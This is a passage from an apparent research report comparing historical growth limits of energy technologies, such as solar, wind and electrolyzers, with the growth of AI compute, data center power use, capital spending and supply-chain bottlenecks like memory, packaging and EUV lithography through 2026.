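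The other reason is that equipment makers try to avoid overbuilding. Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020) illustrates this with a simple model in which solar grows exponentially until it supplies all the world's energy in 2040. By then, factories would be making 18,000 GW of panels a year, twice as much as three years earlier. Because panels last about 35 years, most of those factories would suddenly have no customers. Investors would see this coming and stop building factories much sooner. If panel production instead leveled off at about 3,000 GW a year, the factories would stay busy, but solar would take 30 years longer to reach that point.

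The model explains why growth should slow well before a market is full, but not why it should slow at 1%. The climate researcher Glen Peters objected that older energy sources, except nuclear power, had kept growing exponentially at lower rates as they crowded one another out. Solar also casts doubt on the 1% threshold. The electricity it generates passed 1% of world energy in about 2023, and annual installations have kept rising since.

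### The logistic curve

Many researchers describe the whole process, from slow start to saturation, with a single S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

In this formula, y is capacity at time t, K is the ceiling that capacity approaches, t₀ is the date when capacity reaches half of K, and b sets how steep the curve is. While capacity is far below the ceiling, it grows by a factor of about e^b a year. As capacity rises, its growth rate falls in proportion to 1 − y/K, the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached.

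*Growth dynamics of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2010) measures how long growth lasts by Δt, the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. For a logistic curve with growth rate b, Δt is ln 81 / b, or about 4.4 / b. Kramer and Haigh's 26% a year corresponds to a b of 0.23 and a Δt of 19 years. A technology on that curve grows 1.26x a year at first, about 1.12x a year at half its ceiling and 1.02x a year at 90%.

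The curve describes finished growth much better than it predicts where growth will stop. Two technologies with the same early growth rate look almost identical at first, even if one has a ceiling ten times higher. In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) warn that estimates of the ceiling depend heavily on the last few data points. A slowdown caused by a recession or a subsidy cut can therefore look like permanent saturation.

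### How far a technology grows and how long it takes

*Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) fitted logistic curves to technologies as different as oil refineries, nuclear plants, passenger jets, cars and compact fluorescent bulbs. It compared each technology's ceiling with its Δt. To allow for growth in the energy system, it divided each ceiling by world energy use at the midpoint of the technology's growth.

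Technologies that grew further took longer, and the relation was surprisingly regular:

adjusted K = 25.74 × e^(0.15 × Δt)

The 25.74 has no meaning of its own because it depends on the units. The exponent implies that a technology with ten times the ceiling took about 15 years longer to grow from 10% to 90% of that ceiling.

The formula accounts for 84% of the variation, but it is based on only eight data points. These exclude global wind and solar power, the technologies most likely to break the pattern, because both were still growing exponentially and so had no ceiling to measure.

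Most of the eight points describe the region where a technology first spread widely. Adoption there tends to be slower than in later markets but to reach a higher level. Wilson's example is the car, which took more than 100 years to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated saturation level in the United States and less than 20 in Japan. But Japanese car ownership per person in the 1990s was only about as high as American ownership in the 1930s. A growth rate from a country that adopted a technology late can therefore overstate how fast the whole world could adopt it.

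Wilson and colleagues also applied their method to scenarios from a widely used climate model. To their surprise, clean technologies in those scenarios expanded less than history suggested they could in the time available. This may be because the model's builders set its growth limits too low.

### A 20% limit in a climate model

Napp and colleagues used historical growth rates to test a scenario for limiting warming to 2 °C. They took 20% a year as the fastest historical growth rate for low-carbon energy supply. For example, French nuclear power grew 19% a year from 1977 to 1997, and Danish wind power grew 20% a year from 1977 to 2008. Their model calculates the cheapest mix of technologies that keeps total carbon emissions within a fixed limit. Without growth limits, the model expanded some technologies faster than 20% a year.

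The model still met the 2 °C target when growth in solar, wind and carbon capture was limited to 20% a year, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that this limit put the target out of reach. The model missed the target only after the researchers also limited solar growth to 4% a year after 2040, limited wind growth to 5% a year and required coal plants to run for a minimum share of the time. The lowest warming it could then reach was 2.1 °C, at about twice the original cost.

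The extra limits on solar and wind came from Kramer and Haigh's linear phase and the relation Wilson and colleagues found. The wind limit looks especially doubtful, because Way and colleagues report that wind power grew 23% a year over 30 years. Napp and colleagues acknowledge that some energy sources have grown faster than 20% a year, but they chose a cautious limit because many technologies would have to expand at the same time.

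### Green hydrogen at ordinary and emergency rates

Odenweller and colleagues simulated a range of growth rates for electrolyzers instead of choosing one maximum. Electrolyzers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen is called green if the electricity is renewable. The world had about 0.6 GW of electrolyzers in 2021, and climate scenarios required 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050.

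The simulation is a logistic curve with a moving ceiling:

next year's capacity = C + g × C × (1 − C / C_max)

C is this year's capacity and g is the growth rate while capacity is small. The ceiling, C_max, rises over time with government targets, announced projects and the needs of climate scenarios. For the European Union, it follows targets of 6 GW in 2024, 100 GW in 2030 and 500 GW in 2050. In the model, investors act on these targets five years ahead. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times, each time drawing the 2023 starting capacity and the growth rate at random from ranges they considered plausible.

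For ordinary growth, the study used the rates at which wind and solar capacity grew between 1995 and 2010, measured over seven-year periods. These averaged 39% a year worldwide and 50% in the EU. For emergency growth, it used 11 cases, including American warplanes and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear plants, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. The average was 126% a year, excluding Covid vaccinations, which grew far faster than any other case.

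| Result | Ordinary growth | Emergency growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the EU has 100 GW by 2030 | 0.2% | 49% |
| Green hydrogen's share of EU energy use in 2040 (middle half of simulations) | 3.2–11.2% | 11.7–12.9% |
| Green hydrogen's share of world energy use in 2040 (middle half of simulations) | 0.7–3.3% | 6.6–7.8% |
| Median year of largest additions, EU | about 2040 | before 2035 |
| Median year of largest additions, world | about 2045 | before 2035 |

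The results differ so much because, without the ceiling, capacity would grow 10-fold in seven years at 39% a year and 300-fold at 126%.

In the ordinary case, the simulations showed green hydrogen staying scarce until 2030, but they differed in when the scarcity would end. Around 2040, many simulations showed the EU with either very little capacity or nearly as much as the ceiling allowed. Few fell in between, because a technology that grows exponentially stays small for years and then passes through the middle range quickly.

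The 49% is not a forecast. Only American wartime production grew by more than 100% a year, so the emergency average is higher than any peacetime rate in the data. The probabilities in both cases also assume that governments keep supporting hydrogen.

### Electrolyzers since the simulation

About 0.92 GW of green hydrogen capacity was running in 2023, according to Odenweller and Ueckerdt in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*. The global simulations all assumed more for that year, with a minimum of 1.02 GW and an average of 3.49 GW. Odenweller and Ueckerdt also followed 190 projects due to open in 2023 and found that companies completed on time only 0.3 GW, or 7%, of the 4.3 GW announced by 2021. None of the projects that lacked a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on schedule.

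Capacity has since doubled each year, much faster than wind and solar in the ordinary case. It reached 2 GW in 2024, according to Modern Power Systems, and more than 4 GW in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). The total is still lower than the average simulation implied because the industry started so far behind. To reach the worldwide target of 254 GW in 2030, capacity would have to grow about 2.3x a year for five years, slightly faster than the average emergency rate.

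That looks very unlikely. DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues* reported that potential low-emissions hydrogen production in 2030 had fallen within a year from 49 million to 37 million tonnes annually, and the IEA cut the figure to 27 million in its 2026 review. The IEA is more hopeful about the longer term. According to Argus Media, it regards such corrections as typical of emerging industries and counted $8 billion of investment in 2025, up 80% from 2024.

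The missed targets are weak evidence about how fast factories can make electrolyzers, because manufacturers have more capacity than they need, and some in China sell below cost. The projects mainly lack customers willing to pay more for green hydrogen than for hydrogen made from fossil fuels.

### Solar and hindsight

Solar is the strongest evidence against fixed growth limits. Way and colleagues found that its energy output grew 44% a year for 30 years, a roughly 56,000-fold increase. At Kramer and Haigh's rate of 26% a year, it would have grown about 1,000-fold. Way and colleagues argue that the limits in climate models have been "much too stringent" for clean technologies. They accept that real limits probably exist, but say it is difficult to know where they are.

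A defender of growth limits can reply that people study solar because it succeeded. Suppose that each of 1,000 new technologies has a one-in-ten chance of growing 40% a year through any given decade. On average, one will do so for three decades in a row by luck. A forecaster who models the next technology on that one will expect far too much growth, because the other 999 began with the same prospects.

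Way and colleagues' own data partly support this reply, because few technologies have steadily become cheaper the way solar has. Carbon capture, for example, is no cheaper after 50 years of commercial use.

But solar's success was more than luck. Researchers have tested Way and colleagues' forecasting method on 50 technologies, using only the data available at various past dates. The errors in about 6,000 cost forecasts, some 20 years ahead, were about as large as the method predicted. A technology that has been getting cheaper for many years therefore tends to keep getting cheaper. However, these tests used actual production to predict costs, so they cannot show how fast production could have grown.

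Odenweller and colleagues openly used hindsight to choose the fastest-growing energy technologies in their fastest years. This makes their simulations optimistic, which strengthens their finding that the EU would almost certainly miss its 2030 target at ordinary growth rates. The same choice would make a forecast of a typical new technology's growth misleading.

AI compute already has its own record of rapid growth, so a forecaster does not need to use solar's. But a forecaster who assumes that AI's growth will last as long as solar's did faces the problem of hindsight again.

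### Which findings apply to AI compute

Kramer and Haigh's 1% threshold is a poor guide to AI, which uses energy instead of supplying it. The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, so 1% is about 1,670 terawatt-hours, or a constant 190 GW. At the 1,500 watts per chip of xAI's Colossus, 190 GW would run about 127 million H100s, roughly eight times the processing power in operation at the end of 2025. If chips' processing power per watt keeps improving 1.34x a year, the same 190 GW will support 19 times as much compute after ten years. Companies can also sell AI compute without waiting for old power plants to wear out.

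Their point about supplying industries applies much better. AI's share of each supplier's output is a more useful measure than its share of world energy. AI still uses a small share of advanced wafers but already uses a very large share of memory. The larger that share, the more AI's growth depends on how fast the supplier expands.

Chip suppliers also have reason to fear overbuilding, though the shorter life of chips reduces the risk. If solar capacity grows 26% a year and then stops, replacing panels every 35 years eventually requires about a seventh of the panel factories' peak output. If AI compute grows 2.7x a year and then stops, replacing chips every five years eventually requires about a third of the chip factories' peak output.

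The energy studies mostly measure capacity in gigawatts, so their growth rates are easier to compare with AI's electricity use than with its processing power. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. In Odenweller and colleagues' data, only wartime production grew faster than this rate of 100% a year. However, the leading systems probably grew faster than the AI industry as a whole.

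Infrastructure may matter more than any general growth limit. Napp and colleagues asked energy researchers what mattered most in judging whether a technology could grow as fast as a scenario assumed. Supporting technology and infrastructure came first, and lead time was among the top four factors. Most energy models do not explicitly represent lead time or supporting technology and infrastructure.

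Factories can mass-produce the core of an electrolyzer, but the rest of a hydrogen plant needs custom engineering, which Odenweller and Ueckerdt think makes delays more likely. AI data centers likewise combine mass-produced chips with buildings and grid connections that differ from site to site, so some announced data centers will probably open late. But hydrogen's 7% completion rate is far too pessimistic a guide for data centers, because AI companies already have customers for more compute than they can supply.

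## Data centers from the cloud of the 2010s to the AI buildout of 2026

The world's data centers used hardly any more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the amount of computing they did rose more than sixfold. In the AI buildout, computing has grown much faster, and electricity use has risen with it.

### The cloud boom

Cloud computing lets a company rent computers in someone else's data center instead of buying its own. Amazon began selling it in 2006, and Microsoft and Google followed. Annual reports from these three companies and Facebook (now Meta) show that their combined capital spending grew from about $7 billion in 2010 to $69 billion in 2019, or about 1.3x a year. These totals include offices and Amazon's warehouses. Growth was uneven. Google's spending, for example, almost doubled in 2018 and then fell slightly in 2019.

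The number of sites grew more slowly, at about 1.2x a year. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the largest cloud companies, counted 504 of their big data centers in late 2019, three times as many as at the start of 2013.

In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues published *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, the best-known estimate of how this growth affected electricity use. They measured computing in compute instances, each roughly one server's worth of software, whether it has a physical machine to itself or shares one.

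| Worldwide | Growth, 2010–2018 | Average yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | about 25x | 1.5x |
| Data traffic | more than 10x | 1.3x |
| Compute instances | 6.5x | 1.26x |
| Physical servers | 1.3x | 1.03x |
| Electricity use | 1.06x | 1.01x |

An instance in 2018 could usually do more work than one in 2010, so the 6.5x probably understates the growth in computing.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had found a similar pattern in the United States. In a 2016 report, it estimated that data centers' electricity use rose nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and only 4% from 2010 to 2014. The two studies are not independent, because some researchers worked on both. Both rely on estimates of how many servers were running and how much power each drew, because few owners published their electricity use. The laboratory later lowered its estimate for 2014 from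 about 70 terawatt-hours to about 60. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that computing grew many times faster than electricity use.

### Savings that companies could make only once

In 2010 many companies ran each program on its own server, which sat mostly idle but still drew much of its full power. Virtualization software divides a physical server into several virtual ones, called instances, so it can do the work of many. Masanet and colleagues estimate that the average number of instances per server rose fivefold between 2010 and 2018, so 6.5 times as many instances needed only 1.3 times as many servers.

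Better processors and lower power draw when idle also cut the electricity a server used per computation by a factor of four.

Companies saved electricity by moving their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centers. Engineers measure a data center's overhead by dividing its total electricity use by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. An old server room might have a ratio of 2.0, meaning cooling and other overheads used as much electricity as the computers. A large cloud data center might have a ratio of 1.2, so moving the same computers there cuts electricity use by 40%. Improving the ratio from 1.2 to 1.1 saves only a further 8%, and the ratio cannot fall below 1.0.

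Most of that move is over. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the laboratory's more recent figures. In 2024 the largest cloud companies accounted for 36–40% of American data centers' electricity use, and colocation companies, which rent out space in large data centers, accounted for about 48%. All other sites, including small server rooms, accounted for only 12–16%. If the owners of all those sites could halve their electricity use by moving, the national total for data centers would fall by 6–8%, which is less than a year's growth at recent rates.

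Virtualization offers little further gain for AI because AI chips are too expensive to leave mostly idle, and training a large model can occupy thousands of them for weeks.

Chips, however, are still becoming more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that processing power per watt in the leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34x a year. In the 2010s, all efficiency gains combined raised the number of compute instances per unit of electricity by about 1.25x a year. AI's electricity use is therefore rising mainly because AI compute is growing fast. If AI compute grew only 1.26x a year, as compute instances did in the 2010s, better chips alone would reduce its electricity use.

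American data centers' electricity use began to rise again in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report attributes this partly to servers with AI chips. It estimates that data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023, which is growth of about 18% a year. The 2023 total was 4.4% of the country's electricity use. The report projects 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or growth of 13–27% a year.

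### Spending in the AI years

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to figures the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. That would be 1.77 times the 2025 total. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion, so the 2026 total will probably exceed $725 billion.

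Spending had been growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 1.6x a year. That was still well above the 1.3x a year of the 2010s.

These companies used to pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the four companies and Oracle were on track to spend more on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026 than they took in from operations. They can borrow the difference or use their savings, but their spending cannot grow faster than their income indefinitely.

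Epoch AI estimates that US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 2% for the year, based on $670 billion of spending by the biggest technology companies. This figure is higher partly because it includes data centers those companies build abroad and purchases unrelated to AI.

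Spending on the chips themselves has grown less steadily. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Chip spending grew 3.1x in 2024 but only 1.6x in 2025.

The AI buildout may have accelerated again in 2026. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July was 106% higher than a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centers, according to Fortune. Nvidia's data center revenue for the whole year to January 2023 was $15 billion, according to Epoch AI.

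### Chips and processing power

Installed AI compute has grown much faster than spending. According to Epoch AI, the total processing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, and that of chips from all the major designers about 3.3x a year since 2022.

The stock of AI chips is uncertain because most chip companies do not disclose how many they sell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and by May Epoch AI was using around 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on revenue, prices and analysts' reports. For a single company's chips, the highest plausible value is typically twice the lowest. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's own chips.

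Growth slowed slightly in 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, compared with 3x in 2025. It also found signs, though not statistically significant ones, that additions to capacity were growing more slowly than their average of 2.5x a year since 2024. Buyers may just have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If additions do grow 2.5x in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, which means about 13 million were added that year, and 2.5 times that would add another 33 million.

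Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 400,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.07 million a year later, a 2.7x increase. The power needed to run them rose 2.6x, but their total processing power rose only 2.4x, so that year's growth came entirely from making more chips. Most of the chips in both quarters belonged to the H100 generation, and a quarter of those sold in the 2024 quarter were H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China. In 2025 Nvidia's much more powerful Blackwell chips came to make up most of its sales, and processing power could again grow much faster than the number of chips.

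H100-equivalents also leave out some improvements. Compute capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6x. The usual figures for AI compute may therefore understate how fast useful capacity for agents is growing.

### Megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power. A data center usually needs about twice as much electricity as its chips alone, so running all of them would take roughly 20 gigawatts. All American data centers together used about that much on average in 2023.

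AI's power needs have roughly doubled each year. Pilz and colleagues' figure of 2.0x a year covers only the leading supercomputers, but a rough calculation for the whole industry gives a similar result. The stock of compute tripled in 2025, so if processing power per watt improved 1.34x, the power needed to run it grew about 2.2x.

OpenAI expanded faster than that. Its data center capacity tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its processing power grew around 4x a year, according to Epoch AI.

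The largest individual sites have grown quickly too. In August 2024 the site with the most compute was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. By June 2025 it was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the equivalent of 300,000, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. In September 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

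These records overstate the industry's growth, because companies can concentrate more of their chips at one site. They are still useful evidence about construction, since a single builder has to connect and cool all the equipment in one place.

### Spending multiplied by performance per dollar

Spending and chip improvement together give a rough estimate of how fast new compute is growing:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in processing power per dollar

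The four largest buyers planned to spend 1.77 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute, they would add about 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as they did in 2025.

The 1.4x figure is a compromise between two estimates. Epoch AI found that processing power per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 1.45x a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers rose 1.9x a year while their performance rose 2.5x, which implies that performance per dollar rose only 1.3x a year.

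The result matches the 2.5x growth in quarterly additions that Epoch AI has measured since 2024, but this is partly coincidental because the rows of the table measure different things. The first two use Epoch AI's estimates of inflation-adjusted chip spending, and the last uses the four buyers' total planned spending.

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in processing power per dollar | Growth in new compute |
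|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1x | 1.2x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | 1.6x | 1.9x | 3.1x |
| 2026 | 1.77x (planned) | 1.4x (assumed) | 2.5x |

The 3.1x estimate for 2025 is higher than Epoch AI's other estimate, 2.7x, because it counts chips when they are sold, not when they are installed, and measures their processing power differently.

Performance per dollar improves unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. With the spending planned for 2026, new compute would grow 1.9x if performance per dollar improved by 6%, and 3.5x if it doubled. The timing of new chips can therefore affect one year's growth more than a large change in spending.

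The estimate also assumes that chip spending grows as fast as total capital spending, although chips are only part of the total. The four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the four made about that share of the year's chip purchases, they spent around $140 billion on chips, or about 34% of their capital spending. The rest went on other server parts, networking, buildings, power equipment, ordinary cloud computers and Amazon's warehouses. If chips' share rose to 40% in 2026, chip spending would grow 2.1x and new compute about 2.9x. If the share fell to 30%, perhaps because the companies were putting up buildings for later years, new compute would grow about 2.2x.

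Price rises counteract chip improvement. If suppliers charged 10% more for the same equipment, spending growth of 1.77x would buy only 1.6 times as much of it, and new compute would grow about 2.3x. Epoch AI's performance figures would mostly not reflect such an increase, because they use one fixed price for nearly every chip model. How much compute a dollar buys in 2026 is therefore uncertain, given how scarce memory is.

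In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a similar calculation over a longer period. They estimate that over the past decade investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5x a year and compute per dollar 1.5x. They link these rates to growth of about 4x a year in the compute used for the largest training runs.

Investment in AI hardware grew 2.5x a year over the past decade, partly because it started as a small share of technology companies' budgets and could take money from other projects. As that share rises, AI spending has to grow more in line with total budgets. The planned growth of 1.77x a year is therefore probably a better guide to the next few years, though even that would require very large increases in revenue or borrowing.

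### Cloud and AI growth rates compared

The cloud boom and the AI buildout differ much more in computing and electricity than in spending.

| Yearly multiplier | 2010s | AI years |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | 1.3x (2010–2019) | 1.6x (2023–early 2026), 1.77x (2026 plans) |
| Computing capacity in use | 1.26x (all compute instances, 2010–2018) | about 3.3x (AI compute, since 2022) |
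| Computing per unit of electricity | 1.25x (2010–2018) | 1.34x (leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) |
| Electricity or power needs | 1.01x (all data centers, 2010–2018) | 2.0x (leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) |

At the rates in the table, capital spending doubled about every 32 months in the 2010s and would double in under 15 months at the pace planned for 2026. Computing capacity doubled every three years in the 2010s, while AI compute doubles about every seven months.

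This comparison overstates the change, because the figures for the 2010s cover all data centers and those for the AI years cover only the fastest-growing part. The cloud was the fastest-growing part in the 2010s. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $35 billion in 2019, or 1.5x a year, and its prices were falling, so the amount of computing it sold grew even faster. Even so, AI compute has grown at roughly twice that rate.

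The rise in power needs matters more for future growth. In the 2010s, cloud companies could add computing without using much more electricity. AI companies need new substations and power plants for most of the computing they add, so they depend on some of the same slow-moving suppliers as earlier booms did.

### Announced and delivered capacity

The largest technology companies have tended to spend more than they announced. At the start of 2025, four of them planned to spend about $320 billion that year, and they spent $410 billion. Plans for buildings and power connections have been less reliable.

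In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was planned for 1.2 gigawatts. Its first Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate at more than 200 megawatts. The site was far from finished, but few large construction projects deliver anything useful in their first year or two.

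The European Union's plans are much less advanced. It announced a program of "AI gigafactories" in February 2025 and received 76 expressions of interest by June. A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals, and no construction had begun. A forecast that added the gigafactories to Abilene would combine a site that was already running chips with a program that did not yet have a builder.

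Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes an average of 24 months from approval to its first running chips in the United States and 22 months in the United Arab Emirates. The American average depends heavily on states such as Texas, where permits are relatively easy to get. A data center can also open on time but take years to reach full capacity. Han and colleagues report that one technology company's data center in Indiana may not get its full supply of cooling water until 2031.

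Developers have strong reasons to avoid such delays. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt American data center is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, and opening a year late costs its owner about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $440 million. These estimates depend on many uncertain assumptions, including how much customers will pay for computing in later years, but they help explain why companies accept expensive temporary generators instead of waiting for a cheaper grid connection.

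A delayed data center may reduce the world's AI compute by less than its planned capacity. Chips are the most expensive part of a data center and usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company can often send them to another site that is ready. This works only while some buyers have finished buildings with spare power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that companies may in future sign longer chip contracts with fixed delivery dates. If buildings and power then fell behind, chips could end up in warehouses, and sales figures would overstate the growth of usable compute.

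## How the slowest input sets the pace

Chips, buildings and power cannot replace one another, so the scarcest of them limits how much AI compute companies can add. Economists often describe such cases with a fixed-proportions model:

output = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply of the input / amount needed per unit)

The table applies the model to an invented year of AI chip production.

| Input | Supply | Needed per chip | Chips it allows |
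|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 288 million gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 1.0 million |
| Advanced packaging | 80,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 1.2 million |
| Power capacity | 2.6 gigawatts | 2 kilowatts | 1.3 million |

Companies can use only 1 million chips, because memory runs out first. With 10% more memory, they could use 10% more chips, but with 50% more memory, they could use only 20% more chips, because packaging would then run out.

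The scarcest input today may not be the one that grows most slowly. Suppose memory and packaging grow 1.5x a year and power grows 1.2x. Memory limits output at first, but power becomes the limit after about 14 months. From then on, the number of new chips in use can grow only 1.2x a year.

### Ways around a scarce input

Buyers can use less of a scarce input or replace it with something else. Solar companies cut thinner silicon wafers, and oil companies used trains when the pipelines were full. Recent generations of AI chips, by contrast, have tended to need more memory than the ones before them.

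Buyers can also draw down stocks, but only once. A stock equal to three months' use supports 25% more output for a year, after which output has to fall back to the level that new deliveries can support.

Taking supply from other users can work for much longer. Suppose AI uses 10% of an input whose supply grows 15% a year, and AI's use doubles every year. AI takes the whole supply after n years, where

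0.1 × 2^n = 1.15^n

Solving for n gives ln 10 / ln(2/1.15), or about 4.2 years.

| Year | Total supply | AI's use | AI's share | Left for other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 | 115 | 20 | 17% | 95 |
| 2 | 132 | 40 | 30% | 92 |
| 3 | 152 | 80 | 53% | 72 |
| 4 | 175 | 160 | 91% | 15 |

AI can therefore outgrow its suppliers for years. Other users' supply doesn't shrink in the first two years, but they lose almost all of it over the next two. In year 5, AI's use can grow only 1.26x even if it takes the entire supply, and after that it can grow only 1.15x a year. This slowdown can't be predicted from AI's growth rate, which stays at 2x a year until AI reaches the supply limit. AI's share of the supply is a better guide. For example, an industry that starts with half the supply reaches the limit in 15 months.

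In practice, growth would probably slow sooner and more gradually, because some other users need only a little of the input and will pay almost any price for it. Suppliers may also expand faster once prices rise.

In earlier ramp-ups, relieving one shortage often exposed another. Wartime aircraft makers first lacked machine tools, then struggled to get metals and workers. Machine tools were in surplus by mid-1943. Shale companies ran short of fracturing crews, then pipelines, then railway tank cars. The scarce input was often several steps up the supply chain. Solar panel makers waited for polysilicon, and carmakers waited for chips made by their suppliers' suppliers. How soon data center developers can get gas turbines now depends partly on how fast the turbine makers' suppliers expand.

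### The inputs to AI compute in late 2026

| Input | Present output | Planned growth | Lead time | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | about 65 a year | 1.3x in 2027, perhaps again in 2028 | 12–18 months per machine | no published figure |
| Advanced wafers | just over 1 million a month | about 1.14x a year to 2028 | 3–5 years | about 12% in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | no published total | new plants, mostly from 2028 | 4–5 years for more wafers | over 90% in 2025 |
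| Advanced packaging at TSMC | 106,000–130,000 wafers a month | 1.4x to 2.1x a year | 7–9 months for machines | over 90% in 2025 |
| Large transformers, US | no published total | new and larger factories | 2–3 years | no reliable figure |
| Electricians, US | about 800,000 workers | under 1.01x a year | 4–5 years of training | no reliable figure |
| Grid approvals, US | varies by region | paused in Texas | up to 10 years | varies by region |

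Epoch AI's figures for the shares of wafers, memory and packaging cover only the four largest AI chip designers, so AI's full share is somewhat higher.

### Lithography machines

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of the standard type in 2026, planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

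Annual production of EUV machines would grow about 1.4x a year. But wafer output depends on the stock of machines in the fabs, which grows more slowly. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. If they all still work, the stock would grow only a little over 1.2x a year through 2028.

Faster machines will help. A model due in early 2027 can process 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use. Newer chip designs offset part of the gain because they tend to need more passes through the machine.

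ASML should be able to meet its 2027 target without much construction. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that the company was fitting its expansion into its existing clean rooms. Growth beyond that will be harder. Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reported that ASML said in October it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that the first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not be finished until 2029.

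Logic and memory chipmakers compete for ASML's machines. In the third quarter of 2026, logic accounted for 54% of ASML's equipment revenue and memory for 46%. The inputs to AI compute are therefore not independent, and a rush to expand memory production could slow the expansion of logic.

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A fab that TSMC approves in late 2026 will therefore add little before 2030.

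TSMC is now expanding much faster than it did during the shortage of 2020–2023. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion, about 1.5 times the 2025 figure. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the second Arizona fab should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

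TSMC also expects to double its output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027. These chips brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so total advanced capacity will grow much more slowly. The table uses SEMI's forecast of 14% a year, which dates from 2025 and may be too low given how much chipmakers have since decided to spend.

AI accounted for about 12% of these wafers in 2025, though revenue figures can make this share look larger. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, but Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out that this category includes more than AI. Expensive chips also make up a larger share of revenue than of wafers.

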